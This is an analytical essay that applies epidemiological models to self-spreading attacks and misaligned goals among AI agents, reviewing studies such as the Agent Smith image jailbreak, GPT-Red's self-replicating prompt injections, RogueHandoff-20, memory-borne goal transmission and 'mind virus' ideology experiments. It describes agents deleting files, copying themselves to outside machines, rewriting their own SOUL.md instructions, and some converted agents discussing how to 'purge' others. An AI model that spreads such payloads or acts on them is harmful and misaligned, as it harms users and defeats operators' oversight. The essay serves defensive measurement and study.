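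Copying was almost perfect because the chat software did it, not the model. In every chat, the software moved an image file from one album to another, whether or not the image was the payload. For the image to spread, the search tool only had to select it. When Gu and colleagues flipped, resized or compressed images along the way, using an image meant to withstand such changes, the share of agents with symptoms still rose to about 90%, though it fluctuated after that. But no agent had to describe the image in its own words or redraw it.

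"Recovery" is the part of the model least like biology. An agent recovered when newer images pushed the payload out of its album, without detecting anything or becoming more resistant. In the standard setting the album held ten images, so recovery took ten more chats as the answerer, or about 20 rounds on average, and most of the spread was over by then.

The equation assumes that γ is constant, but in the album it is not. If the album holds only two images, a copy of the payload lasts about four rounds, so γ is about 1/4. Even if every exposure succeeds, the equation then gives a long-run share of 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 50%. In the simulations with two-image albums, however, the share of agents with symptoms passed 90% after about 23 rounds.

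The likely explanation is that carriers kept receiving new copies. In the SIS model, contact between two infected hosts has no effect. In the simulation, a carrier that receives the image again holds a fresh copy, so its time as a carrier starts over. Carriers therefore stay infected longer as their number grows, and γ falls during the outbreak. Gu and colleagues note that β and γ may vary and treat them as averages. An average over a whole outbreak can make the curve fit afterwards, but anyone who used γ from the first few rounds to forecast the final level of infection would have greatly underestimated it. The threshold still holds, because at the start there are hardly any other carriers to supply new copies.

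The length of the album also affected β. In one series of runs, increasing the length from two images to six raised the share of agents with symptoms at round 16 from 54% to 88%. A further increase to ten lowered it to 78%, apparently because the search tool selected the payload less often when there were more harmless images. The equation has separate symbols for transmission and recovery, but in this system changing one setting would have changed both.

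Some outbreaks of weaker versions of the image failed even though the image kept passing from album to album. β stayed high, but α dropped as the conversations developed and carriers stopped producing the exact harmful text. They often produced something similar, which the researchers did not count. Somebody who monitored only harmful outputs would have thought the outbreak was ending while most agents still had the image. Epidemiologists know this problem well from diseases with many silent carriers, and the analogy is useful here because it suggests searching the albums as well as the outputs.

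### Text that copies itself

The image in *Agent Smith* spread without any agent following an instruction to pass it on. A text prompt worm usually needs the agent to follow such an instruction, because the model has to write the payload into its own output. In the same population of 256 agents, Gu and colleagues fed one agent a text meant to persuade agents to spread harmful content, and in another test they used an image with written instructions in it. Neither affected any agent. The contacts, model and albums were the same, but R0 was roughly 4 to 10 for the original image and apparently zero for the other two payloads.

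 (In the standard setting, a carrier asks about ten questions before newer images displace the payload, so R0 is roughly 10β, and the speed of the spread implies a β well above 0.4.)

Two other demonstrations from 2024 showed that text can spread under more favourable conditions. Morris II, the email worm, appeared in March. PromptRiskDB, a database of threats to AI systems, lists it as an exercise, not an attack. Like the image, it relies on storage and search to spread. Later that year, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* described injected instructions that pass from one cooperating language-model agent to the next.

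In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its own, much newer models could reproduce such a payload. The finding came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. During the training of GPT-5.6, OpenAI also gave GPT-Red the goal of making the target model repeat the injection in an output that others could see, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade press report.

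The attacker succeeded in several simulated settings. In the simplest, an agent replied to an email and included the entire original message, hidden instructions and all. In another, an agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the injection into a file. In a third, a series of messages in Slack, the workplace chat program, distracted an agent from its task and led it to repost the injection. The target was a research model based on GPT-5.4-mini in the email and file cases, and GPT-5.5 in the Slack case.

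*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tool calls, and points out that the published examples show one agent copying the injection, not a chain of agents. The examples establish one part of the analogy, that the agent reproduces the payload. For an epidemic, a second agent would have to read the copy, obey it and pass it on to a third.

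The examples also show only that an agent can copy a payload, not how often it would, because GPT-Red searches for injections that work. Not every copy reaches a new host. An email reply goes back to the sender, so two correspondents could send the same payload back and forth indefinitely without affecting anyone else. To estimate R0 in a real company, one would have to know who else receives the copies and whose agents read them.

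OpenAI's post described only simulated environments, but some reporting went well beyond what OpenAI had observed. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 cited the post in *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词* to support the claim that models might already have planted self-replicating prompts all over the web.

### When the model copies itself

In October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which studied whether a model could install and run copies of itself on cheap internet-connected devices such as Android TV boxes. Newspapers also covered this report under the name "AI worms", but such a worm would spread the model's weights, which it could carry along or download again from a public site. A prompt worm does not copy the weights, and it needs a working agent on the receiving system to read it.

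Zhou and Freeman tested the steps of this process separately and together. One model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Based on the rate of improvement in small models, Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match that ability by the end of 2026. The security company Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) makes clear that the experiments did not involve an autonomous worm loose on the internet.

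An epidemic model of such a worm would resemble the models of Code Red more than the equation for *Agent Smith*, because the hosts are countable devices that may become immune once cleaned and patched. However, a single device may not be the right unit to treat as a host. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a program in the Anthropic experiments that divided itself among 15 Android TV boxes and used a little of the computing power of each. If one working copy needs 15 boxes, a single captured box is not yet a case, and counting captured boxes would overstate the number of worms able to reproduce.

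Zhou and Freeman suggest that a worm of this kind may be slow, with a doubling time of days. Even if this projection were exact, it would not determine R0, which also depends on how long devices stay infected. Suppose the number of cases doubles every three days. If owners clean an affected device after 30 days on average, R0 is about 8, and defenders would have to prevent seven out of eight infections to stop the spread. If owners clean it after three days, R0 is about 1.7, and defenders would have to prevent only a little over 40% of infections. Zhou and Freeman's concern that there would be no central point at which to shut the worm down is therefore partly a concern about γ, since somebody would have to find and clean the devices one by one.

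## Can a reproduction number be measured for AI agents?

In the *Agent Smith* simulation, the software controlled which agents chatted and how long an image stayed in an album, so the researchers could calculate R0 from settings they had chosen. A company's working agents have no such settings, so finding their R0 requires measuring how often one agent reads another's output, how often the reader adopts what it finds and passes it on, and how long an affected agent keeps producing more. Most experiments so far have measured only part of this, usually whether an agent acts on unsafe content it has read.

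### Seeding, contagion and recovery

Wu and colleagues set out most fully what one would have to measure. Their starting point was two incidents, the Hugging Face intrusion and the DSEWiki episode, in which OpenAI agents coordinated through unauthorised message boards. Their account separates three processes. Seeding happens when a session working on a legitimate task starts doing something prohibited without having picked it up from another agent. Contagion happens when a second session takes in the first one's output and adopts the same strategy. Recovery happens when a session drops the strategy by itself, or when an operator resets or isolates it. (They call seeding "accidental mutation", which is an odd choice, because in epidemiology a mutation alters a pathogen that already exists.)

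Seeding can be rare per decision but common across a company. If a session goes wrong on its own once in 10,000 decisions, and the company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day, the chance of at least one seed that day is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. This calculation assumes the decisions are independent. Agents that share weights and instructions may instead go wrong together, producing no seeds on many days and a large number on a few.

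What follows a seed depends on contagion and recovery. If all sessions are alike, the model reduces to

R0 = dq

where d is the average number of hand-offs that an affected session makes before it recovers, and q is the adoption probability. This is the β/γ of the SIR model, with the contacts collected into one number and the chance of adoption in the other. Suppose an affected session hands work to two others an hour and lasts three hours. Then d is 6, and if q is 0.2, R0 is 1.2. Detecting affected sessions in half the time would lower R0 to 0.6. Making seeds ten times rarer would leave it at 1.2, so outbreaks would start less often but could grow just as large.

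Since the cases are sessions, d depends on the deployment and not only on the model.

q should also exclude dead-end hosts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a similar formula, R = kp, where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that any one of those readers obeys the payload and also sends it to others. On a forum where everyone reads every post, k is the whole population except the author. With 1,001 agents, R exceeds the threshold of 1 when p is just above 0.1%.

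### Two model families together

A single d and q are not enough if a company uses two model families that differ in how readily they adopt a payload or in which agents they hand work to. For mixed populations like this, epidemiologists use a next-generation matrix. *Mathematical epidemiology* explains that each entry is the number of new cases that one case in a given group causes in the same or another group. R0 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, the factor by which cases eventually multiply each generation. *Construction of next-generation matrices* (Diekmann et al., 2009) traces this definition to a 1990 paper.

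Suppose that agents from family A draft documents and agents from family B review them, so that most hand-offs go from one family to the other. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Caused by one case in A | Caused by one case in B |
|---|---|---|
| New cases in A | 2 hand-offs × 0.1 = 0.2 | 5 hand-offs × 0.3 = 1.5 |
| New cases in B | 3 hand-offs × 0.2 = 0.6 | 2 hand-offs × 0.1 = 0.2 |

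The largest eigenvalue is 0.2 + √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 1.15, so the payload can keep spreading. If each family made all its hand-offs internally, R0 would be 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for A and 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 for B. Separate tests would correctly show that neither family could sustain an outbreak alone, but they would miss that hand-offs between the families let the payload keep spreading through the company.

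Counting the cases that the first case causes doesn't give R0 either, because the count depends on where the first case is. A first case in A causes 0.8 new cases on average, and one in B causes 1.7. Diekmann et al. (1990) defined R0 by the cases that a "typical" infected individual causes, and this example shows why the definition needs the word "typical". After several generations, about 61% of new cases are in A and 39% in B, and the average over this mix is 0.61 × 0.8 + 0.39 × 1.7, which is again about 1.15.

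The matrix also shows where a defence would help. Halving the hand-offs from A to B lowers R0 to 0.87, and outbreaks then average about six cases if they start in A and twelve if they start in B. Stopping all spread within the two families, while leaving the hand-offs between them unchanged, lowers R0 only to 0.95.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a general test for whether two groups that are each below the threshold can sustain spread together. They can if the product of the two between-group entries is larger than the product of the two shortfalls, where each shortfall is 1 minus a within-group entry. Here the first product is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 and the second is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they can. The paper's own example, which also uses invented numbers, has within-group entries of 0.75 and 0.45 and an R0 of 1.09. Applying the test to a real company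 would require all four entries, including the two between-group entries, which can't be measured by testing each model separately.

### What RogueHandoff-20 measured

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, to study adoption. In each of its 20 simulated scenarios, such as processing a refund, releasing software or handling medical data, the model could take a prohibited action or complete the work safely. The researchers ran every scenario in three versions. In the normal version, the model received a legitimate task. In the direct version, it received a request for the prohibited action. In the inherited version, it received the unfinished history of an earlier session that had already accepted that request, and its only new instruction was to continue.

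Natural failures are hard to collect on demand, so the researchers generated the histories with a Qwen model whose refusals somebody had weakened. They counted harm only if the tested model then carried out the prohibited action itself, according to a log that it could not alter. The main results cover four routes, a route being a model as reached through a particular service:

| Route | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after an inherited history |
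|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

If the inherited histories had worked only because they contained a harmful request, direct requests should have worked about as often (see the last two columns). But for deepseek-v4-flash, nine scenarios changed from harmless to harmful when the model inherited the history, and none changed the other way. The difference for Qwen3.8-27B was negligible, with two scenarios changing one way and one the other, but that model had already complied with nearly every direct request. A developer who tests only whether a model refuses harmful requests will therefore probably overestimate how well it resists continuing unsafe work that another agent has begun.

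The benchmark did not measure q, the adoption probability, so the harm rates in the last column cannot simply be put into R0 = dq. If they were, q would range from 0.40 to 0.95, and R0 would exceed 1 once an affected session made between 1.1 and 2.5 hand-offs, which many agents surely do. But the harm rate could be higher or lower than q. It could be higher because a session that carries out the prohibited action may write nothing for others to read, which makes it a dead-end host. It could be lower because a session that declines to act, and so does no harm, may still transmit the plan by copying it into its summary for a colleague.

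Adoption also seems to depend heavily on how much of the history the model receives. When deepseek-v4-flash received a quarter, half or three quarters of each history, it did harm in none of 60 runs, compared with 85% of runs with complete histories. An agent that summarises its work before handing it over might therefore have a very different q from one that forwards everything. The tested models also received the history as their own preceding work, which may carry more authority than a message from another agent.

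Wu and colleagues audited 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found that one, mini-SWE-agent, by default let two supposedly separate runs exchange data over a network. This shows that a channel exists, but the researchers supplied the address for the transfer themselves, so the test cannot show how often agents would find the channel or read anything through it. They acknowledge that they did not measure contact rates, onward spread or recovery.

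Recovery is easy to overestimate from data like these, because a model can do no harm without correcting itself. Deepseek-v4-flash did not complete the task safely in any of its 60 harmless runs; 22 timed out and the other 38 ended with the task unresolved.

### Why zero out of 20 is weak evidence

Three of the four routes did no harm in any of their 20 normal tasks. A model that does harm on 13.9% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of completing 20 without harm, since (1 − 0.139)^20 ≈ 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out only rates above 13.9%. For a company that runs 10,000 such tasks a day, it is consistent with anywhere from zero to almost 1,400 seeds a day.

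More runs would help, but showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even this assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the company's actual work, and Wu and colleagues' 20 scenarios differ a good deal from one another. The benchmark does support their more modest claim that even if a model rarely starts something unsafe, it can still often continue something unsafe that is already under way.

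### From one session to the next

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether a misaligned goal, meaning one the user would not endorse, could pass from one agent session to a second. They gave the first session instructions that made it pursue such a goal. This session could not act on the goal, for instance because it lacked a tool or permission, but it could write to a memory that persists between sessions. The second session, with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, then read the memory in a setting where the action was possible. The researchers counted a success only if the first session recorded the goal and the second carried it out.

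They tested 11 models on 20 scenarios and pooled results for the ten models they could evaluate fully. When the first session's instructions stated the goal explicitly, and sometimes hinted that it should carry over to later sessions, 58% of runs succeeded, ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under a weaker prompt describing only the agent's values and beliefs, the pooled rate was 18%. When the first session also had ordinary instructions, the misaligned action never occurred, which shows that the second session's behaviour depended on what had happened in the first.

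An automated search looked for instructions that worked on each model in each scenario, so the percentages partly reflect how well the search went and are not natural frequencies. Das and colleagues present their result as evidence that this kind of transmission can happen, and they don't estimate how often it does.

Some of their other experiments bear on the missing parts of R0. They removed memory and left only files that persisted between sessions. On the same set of model and scenario pairs, success fell from 71% to 11%, although first sessions still wrote the goal to a file 74% of the time. The main obstacle was that second sessions often didn't open the file, whereas the software had loaded the memory automatically, so in epidemic terms much of the fall came from fewer contacts.

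They also put up to 100 unrelated sessions between writing the note and acting on it. In five of the eight tests in which the memory grew substantially, the goal remained about as effective as at the start. In another, an intervening session added a warning that the note was malicious, and later sessions stopped acting on it. This is a good example of recovery, but the warning protected every later session that read the same memory, and an SIR model with separate hosts would not represent that shared protection.

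A goal sometimes passed more easily between two models than within one. In a scenario where an agent copies itself to an outside machine, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on its own notes in one of eight runs, but on notes from the weaker GPT-5 Mini in five of eight. Eight runs are very few, and the researchers found 12 such cases among pairs they had chosen. Still, each entry in a next-generation matrix depends on both the writer and the reader, and testing GPT-5.6 Sol only on its own notes would have missed this case.

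### Why one link is not a population

Suppose 100 later sessions read a misaligned note, 20 act on it, and none writes anything new. The first case has caused 20 others, but those cause none, so the chain stops and R0 is zero. The note behaves like a contaminated well. Now suppose that, on average, two of the 20 also write the goal into other memories, each of which 100 more sessions read with the same result. Each writer then produces an average of two new writers, R0 is 2, and the goal can spread from memory to memory. Das and colleagues would find the same success rate in both cases, because they measured whether the second session acted, not whether it wrote the goal down again.

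Even a chain of several transmissions is not enough to calculate a reproduction number without contact and recovery rates. The same is true of the per-hop infection rates that researchers have reported for self-spreading ideas, or "mind viruses". In *AgentWorm* (2026), one version of the payload passed from agent to agent with a success rate of 0.86 per hop in 30 short chains. The paper multiplies such rates by an assumed number of contacts per cycle, so the result depends heavily on that assumption. Its graphs label the product R0, although it is the number of infections per cycle, not per case.

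With five contacts per cycle, the product is 4.3. If operators clean half of all affected agents each cycle, a case lasts two cycles on average and R0 would be 8.6. If they clean only 5%, R0 would be 86 with the same measured success rate. The larger figure also requires an affected agent to keep contacting new agents, since one that writes to the same five contacts can't turn more than five clean agents into cases.

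A curve of cases over time cannot fully replace records of who affected whom. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted SIS and SIR models to the share of alarmed agents in a simulated evacuation shelter. The fits to individual runs could not determine β or γ separately, although the ratio β/γ, which is R0, was fairly stable. But no single pair of values reproduced both phases of the outbreak, and the fitted ratio means little if the model is wrong. The ratio also doesn't show whether a defender should reduce contacts or speed up recovery.

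### An estimate from complete logs

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes much closer to a real measurement. Its researchers simulated groups of 30 personal assistants that could not message each other but read files that other people's assistants had written. They started each outbreak with three planted files and ran four models on three networks, for 12 runs in all. Because the logs recorded what every assistant read, the researchers could assign most new cases to a parent, generally the affected assistant whose file the new case had read last. They then counted each case's offspring:

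| Model | Cases in steps 0–15 | R for those cases | R for cases in steps 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 1.59 | 0.68 |

R fell later in the runs partly because fewer clean assistants remained, as an epidemic model would predict, and partly because late cases had less time to affect others. The early values are closest to R0, but they still underestimate it somewhat if some of the group was already affected.

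On separate, smaller networks, the researchers distinguished contact with the payload from adoption of its goal. Between 18% and 55% of the files that clean assistants read carried the payload, depending on the model. When a file did, the reader adopted the goal 69% to 100% of the time. Much of the difference in contact came from affected GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 assistants reproducing the payload in their files about half as often as the other two models did, which a test of adoption alone would not have shown.

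The values of R are uncertain because spread was uneven. Of the affected assistants, 53% passed the payload to nobody, while one Kimi-K2.6 assistant passed it to 19 others. Without that assistant, the early R for Kimi-K2.6 would be about 1.4. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range of 0.6 to 3.6 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.8 to 1.8 for GPT-5.6 Luna, so neither range on its own excludes an R below 1.

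These values also describe an artificial population. The researchers fixed in advance who would read what, and designed the schedules so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone, so an R above 1 is partly a result of the design. The attacker also had a way to keep copies of the payload intact between hand-offs, so R does not measure what the assistants would have passed on unaided. The study shows that R can be counted from good logs, but it doesn't provide a value that a company could use.

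### What a deployment would have to log

A company would first need a rule for what counts as a case and as the same payload, and then records of at least these events:

| Record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Start, end and reset of every session, with its model and instructions | To count the population and group sessions for a next-generation matrix |
| Every message, file and memory entry that a session reads, with its author and version | To count contacts and find each case's parent |
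| Exposures that produced no case | To estimate the adoption probability |
| What an affected session does and writes afterwards | To distinguish dead-end hosts from those that transmit |
| When each case ends, and whether through self-correction, reset or deletion | To estimate recovery |
| How long affected files and memory entries remain readable | To include spread that continues after their author has recovered |

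The last record is easy to overlook because people have nothing quite like it. In one *Share-Borne AI Virus* run, a single file kept affecting assistants for 41 steps. Of the run's 30 cases, 22 traced back to that file, 14 of them directly and the rest through those assistants and their successors. Resetting the assistant that wrote the file would not have removed it.

Even with all these records, the company has to estimate the reproduction number from early cases, follow them long enough to see all their offspring, and combine many outbreaks, including those that died out immediately. Averaging over every case in a finished outbreak always gives a number below 1, however fast the payload spread. Each case apart from the seeds has one parent, so an outbreak that starts with one seed and grows to 30 agents has 29 offspring among 30 cases, an average of 0.97.

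The company also has to separate transmission from other causes. *Compositional Threat Analysis* treats a faulty release, or a broadcast that reaches many agents at once, as an external force, so the affected agents do not count as one another's secondary cases. Logs alone cannot show whether reading another session's output caused the misconduct, so the company would also need to rerun sessions with that output removed.

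Most companies will have few real outbreaks to study, and they can hardly release something harmful to create more. But they can measure contacts safely. Wu and colleagues recommend placing harmless, newly generated markers in one run and checking whether another run can read them. A company could extend this by leaving markers in ordinary files and messages and recording which sessions read them during normal work. This would give it an estimate of d for its own agents. It could then study adoption and onward copying in an isolated replica of the system.

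## What is the pathogen when an idea or a persona spreads?

An exact copy of an image or text is easy to recognise in a second agent. It is much harder to tell whether two agents have caught the same thing when each rewords an idea before passing it on, or when similar characters appear in thousands of separate chatbot conversations. People have called such ideas and characters viruses or parasites, usually without specifying what passes from host to host.

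### An ideology in a team of coding agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studied ideas and goals that lead the agents adopting them to spread them further. In *Agent Smith* the chat software did the copying, but in *Mind Viruses* one agent had to persuade another in ordinary messages, so the ideas and goals spread more like a rumour than a computer worm.

The researchers first put six agents to work on a shared coding project. One of them, the seed, was instructed to hold an ideology and win the others over to it, and could only send messages. The other five could write files, run commands, message each other and keep private notes. The ideologies tested were whale welfare, AI welfare, the global dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. After 30 turns, the software warned the five that their contexts were about to be wiped and gave them a last chance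 to write down what mattered to them. A language model scored the notes from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection.

The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The benign ideas spread more widely. Some converted agents dropped their coding work and discussed how to "purge" agents that had not joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare, and only one of 20 trials had an agent go as far as sending a command to the cloud system it was running on.

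In most of these runs, the seed could message all five colleagues directly, so the infection rate could be high even if none of them passed the idea on. When the seed could reach only one colleague, who then had to convince the rest, few agents adopted the ideology. The experiment therefore mostly measured how persuasive one agent was.

The scoring rules also show how hard it is to define a case. An agent that retold the seed's whale story and asked others to pass it on scored only 1. To score 3, it had to add something of its own, such as a new argument or a plan to help whales. These rules are a reasonable test of conviction, but they are odd as a test of infection because they count an agent as healthy if it repeats a message to everyone without being convinced by it. An epidemic model would treat that agent as a carrier.

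### Chains of meetings

The second experiment tested whether an idea could survive many hops from agent to agent. Each agent had its own computer and met one other agent at a time, with ten turns each to exchange messages. The software wiped the agents' contexts between meetings, so an idea could persist only in files. The software inserted the text of one file, SOUL.md, into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before anything else. An agent could change its future instructions by editing its own SOUL.md.

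Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop, divided among the agents infected at the previous hop. The proportion of meetings that produced a new infection is an estimate of p, the chance that an infected agent infects a clean one when they meet. They say that the idea will tend to spread exponentially if agents meet more than 1/p others. This is the same as requiring R0 = dq to exceed 1, where d is the number of others each agent meets, with p in place of q.

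The most detailed figures come from payloads that asked for a particular action, ranging from writing an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files:

| Spreading agent | Infected the other agent | Failed to pass the payload on | Other agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, with the payload planted in SOUL.md | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent that had saved it in SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
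| Later agent that had saved it in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

With p = 0.55, an infected agent has to meet about 1.8 clean agents to sustain the spread, and with p = 0.17 about 5.9. Most of the difference comes from the infected agent's behavior. An agent that had saved the payload in an ordinary file often missed or dismissed it after the wipe and never mentioned it. When it did pass the payload on, the other agent adopted it 55% of the time, compared with 71% when the infected agent had the payload in SOUL.md. So p combines the chance that an infected agent passes the payload on with the chance that the other agent adopts it, and a defender could reduce either.

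Of the infected agents, 88% had saved the payload in SOUL.md. If that share holds from one generation to the next, the average p is about 0.50, so two meetings per infected agent would reach the threshold. But the experiment favored spread. The software had connected the agents automatically and given most of them nothing else to do, and the researchers had selected payloads that survived at least five hops. Agents with coding tasks spread the payloads less, mainly because they kept working on the tasks and didn't pass anything on. Telling agents that they were on a social network also reduced spread, because they trusted the messages less.

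Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to these payloads and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly so, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet GPT-5.4 had completely resisted AI supremacy in the coding team. Susceptibility therefore depends on the payload as well as the model, so labeling each model "immune" or "susceptible" would be misleading. A one-paragraph warning about mind viruses in SOUL.md almost completely stopped the spread. The researchers then tried more than 150 other payloads against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents with this warning, and none spread past the first hop.

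### The same infection rate with different content

The most important result for the metaphor is that in some ten-hop chains whose payload was an ideology, the infection rate held steady while the ideology score fell. The researchers counted an agent as infected if its files held anything likely to be passed on, regardless of content. They measured the ideology separately by asking each infected agent questions designed to reveal it and scoring the answers from 0 to 2.

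A payload about American dominance, for example, ended up as a document about agents' dependence on the Linux machines they ran on. A payload about AI rights lost the part about rights but kept a promise to treat the next agent as real. Papadopoulos and colleagues say such changes happened because agents merged the payload with the helpful instructions already in their SOUL.md, and because each agent retold it in its own words, often making it more acceptable.

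Someone who counted infected agents in such a chain would report that one virus had spread for ten generations, while someone who asked the agents about America would report that it had died out. Both would be right by their own definition of a case, but the two definitions give different reproduction numbers. Suppose each carrier meets three uninfected agents and passes something on in 40% of those meetings, so R0 is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If a retelling preserves the ideology 80% of the time, the ideology's reproduction number is only 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The number of carriers keeps growing, but after ten hops only about 11% of them still hold the original belief.

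Biological pathogens mutate too, and influenza changes enough that vaccines need regular updates, but a descendant of an influenza virus still causes influenza. In these chains, the part that made the payload harmful could disappear while the behavior of passing something on continued. A defender might then see a large outbreak that no longer did much harm, and a filter for the original text would miss most of it.

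Some payloads did keep their ideology for ten hops, generally because they included instructions to copy the text word for word. An epidemic model assumes faithful copying, but here it usually depended on those instructions. When the researchers moved six ideologies from the coding team to the chain without adapting them, three lasted ten hops, but the agents' answers showed little of the original ideology.

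Changes could also make a payload spread better. In another test, the four action payloads went through 20 hops, and the researchers deleted every file except SOUL.md between meetings to compare a single text. All four payloads reached the last hop. Two accumulated changes. In the other two, altered copies appeared but soon died out, and most surviving copies matched the original. The researchers then tested versions from the last hop in 50 new meetings each, and some altered versions of the two payloads that had accumulated changes infected more agents than the originals had.

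This is some evidence of natural selection, since the versions differed, agents copied the differences, and the differences seemed to affect how well each version spread. But an infection rate based on 50 meetings can easily be off by 14 percentage points, and choosing the best of several versions makes the improvement look larger than it is. One surviving text also contained an explicit invitation for agents to change it. A standard model of mutation can't represent this, because it treats mutations as copying errors that occur at a rate independent of the pathogen's genes.

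### Sperber's attractors

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber had anticipated this problem for human culture. From the 1980s he argued for an "epidemiology of representations", which would explain culture by asking why some ideas spread widely and last in a population. He took these population-level questions from epidemiology but rejected the idea that minds copy ideas as cells copy viruses. Listeners usually rebuild an idea from partial evidence, using what they already know and find interesting. Sperber thought that ideas therefore normally change as they are passed on, whereas mutation is the exception when a virus is copied.

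Folk tales can stay recognisable for centuries even if every retelling changes them. Sperber's explanation was that people's minds work in similar ways, so their retellings tend to move towards the same few forms, which he called attractors. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) applies this theory to chains of language models and makes the testable prediction that different versions of a text should end up with similar properties from a broad range of starting points.

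A simple model shows how this differs from inheritance. Let xₙ be some measurable property of a text after n retellings, such as how strongly it favours one country, and let a be the attractor. If each retelling closes a fraction k of the remaining gap, then

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + k(a − xₙ)

and the difference between two chains that started from different texts shrinks by a factor of 1 − k at each hop. With k = 0.3, less than 3% of the difference is left after ten hops. If the agents copied faithfully instead, k would be zero and the difference would last indefinitely. In the first case, knowing the agents helps more than knowing the payload to predict what they will say after ten hops. In the second case the payload matters most, as it does with a disease.

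Language models show some of this behaviour even when nobody is trying to spread anything. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) had models repeatedly paraphrase or translate a text. When the model always chose the most likely next word, the text typically stopped changing or entered a short cycle of versions. More generally, the text could also keep diverging. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) followed five runs of model-to-model transmission for ten generations. The runs became more alike, and each generation changed about 16% less than the one before. The paper interprets the end point as the model's built-in expectations about language. But the five runs were already quite similar at the start, so they are only weak evidence that very different texts would converge.

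The drift that Papadopoulos and colleagues observed fits Sperber's account, since the retellings moved towards what the agents found acceptable. But they did not test whether chains with different ideologies grew more alike, and showing that there was an attractor would require comparing the late texts from different chains.

They did investigate why their successful payloads were full of the same strange language about consciousness, resonance, persistence and agents as "nodes" in a network, even when the topic was whales. One explanation is that such language helps a payload spread, so selection favoured it. The other is that Kimi K2.5, the model that wrote the payloads, tends to write this way when asked for a self-spreading idea.

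To find out, they compared successful payloads with new ones that Kimi K2.5 had written in response to the same request but that had undergone no selection:

| Theme | New payloads, reworded request | New payloads, original request | Payloads selected for spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes, mirrors | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |
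| A coming "convergence" | 45% | 50% | 14% |

Most of the themes were about as common before selection as after it, but convergence became much rarer. How often consciousness and persistence appeared depended heavily on the wording of the request and hardly at all on selection. Of the five other models tested, all but Llama 3.3 70B also produced many of the themes. The themes may help payloads spread a little, since removing them weakened some payloads, especially the harmful ones, but others spread well without them.

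Biologists often infer common descent from shared features that would be unlikely to arise twice. Finding the same mystical vocabulary in a hundred agents is not enough to infer that they infected each other, because models can produce that vocabulary independently.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where the accounts belong to AI agents, is a natural place to look for mind viruses. It opened in January 2026, and within days its agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness and founding a religion called Crustafarianism.

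Papadopoulos and colleagues built a replica forum and filled it with posts by six agents. A clean agent browsed it and came across a post carrying the payload. If the agent saved the payload in its files, the researchers wiped its context, moved the forum forward two hours and checked whether it wrote a post that infected the next agent. After long searches with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, they found posts that could infect one agent, but none that could infect the second, even when the payload was harmless. Agents treated posts as suspect, and those that did adopt the payload mixed it with everything else they had read, so their own posts were too diluted to convince other agents. The only moderately successful method used ordinary malware to install the payload in SOUL.md, so agents didn't have to retell it accurately. This worked in about 60% of attempts on Gemini 3 Flash, for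 the single hop the researchers tested.

The replica was small, and agents in the second phase often recognised the other accounts, which may have made posting seem pointless. But the researchers think spreading a payload would be even harder on the real site, where the posts are more varied.

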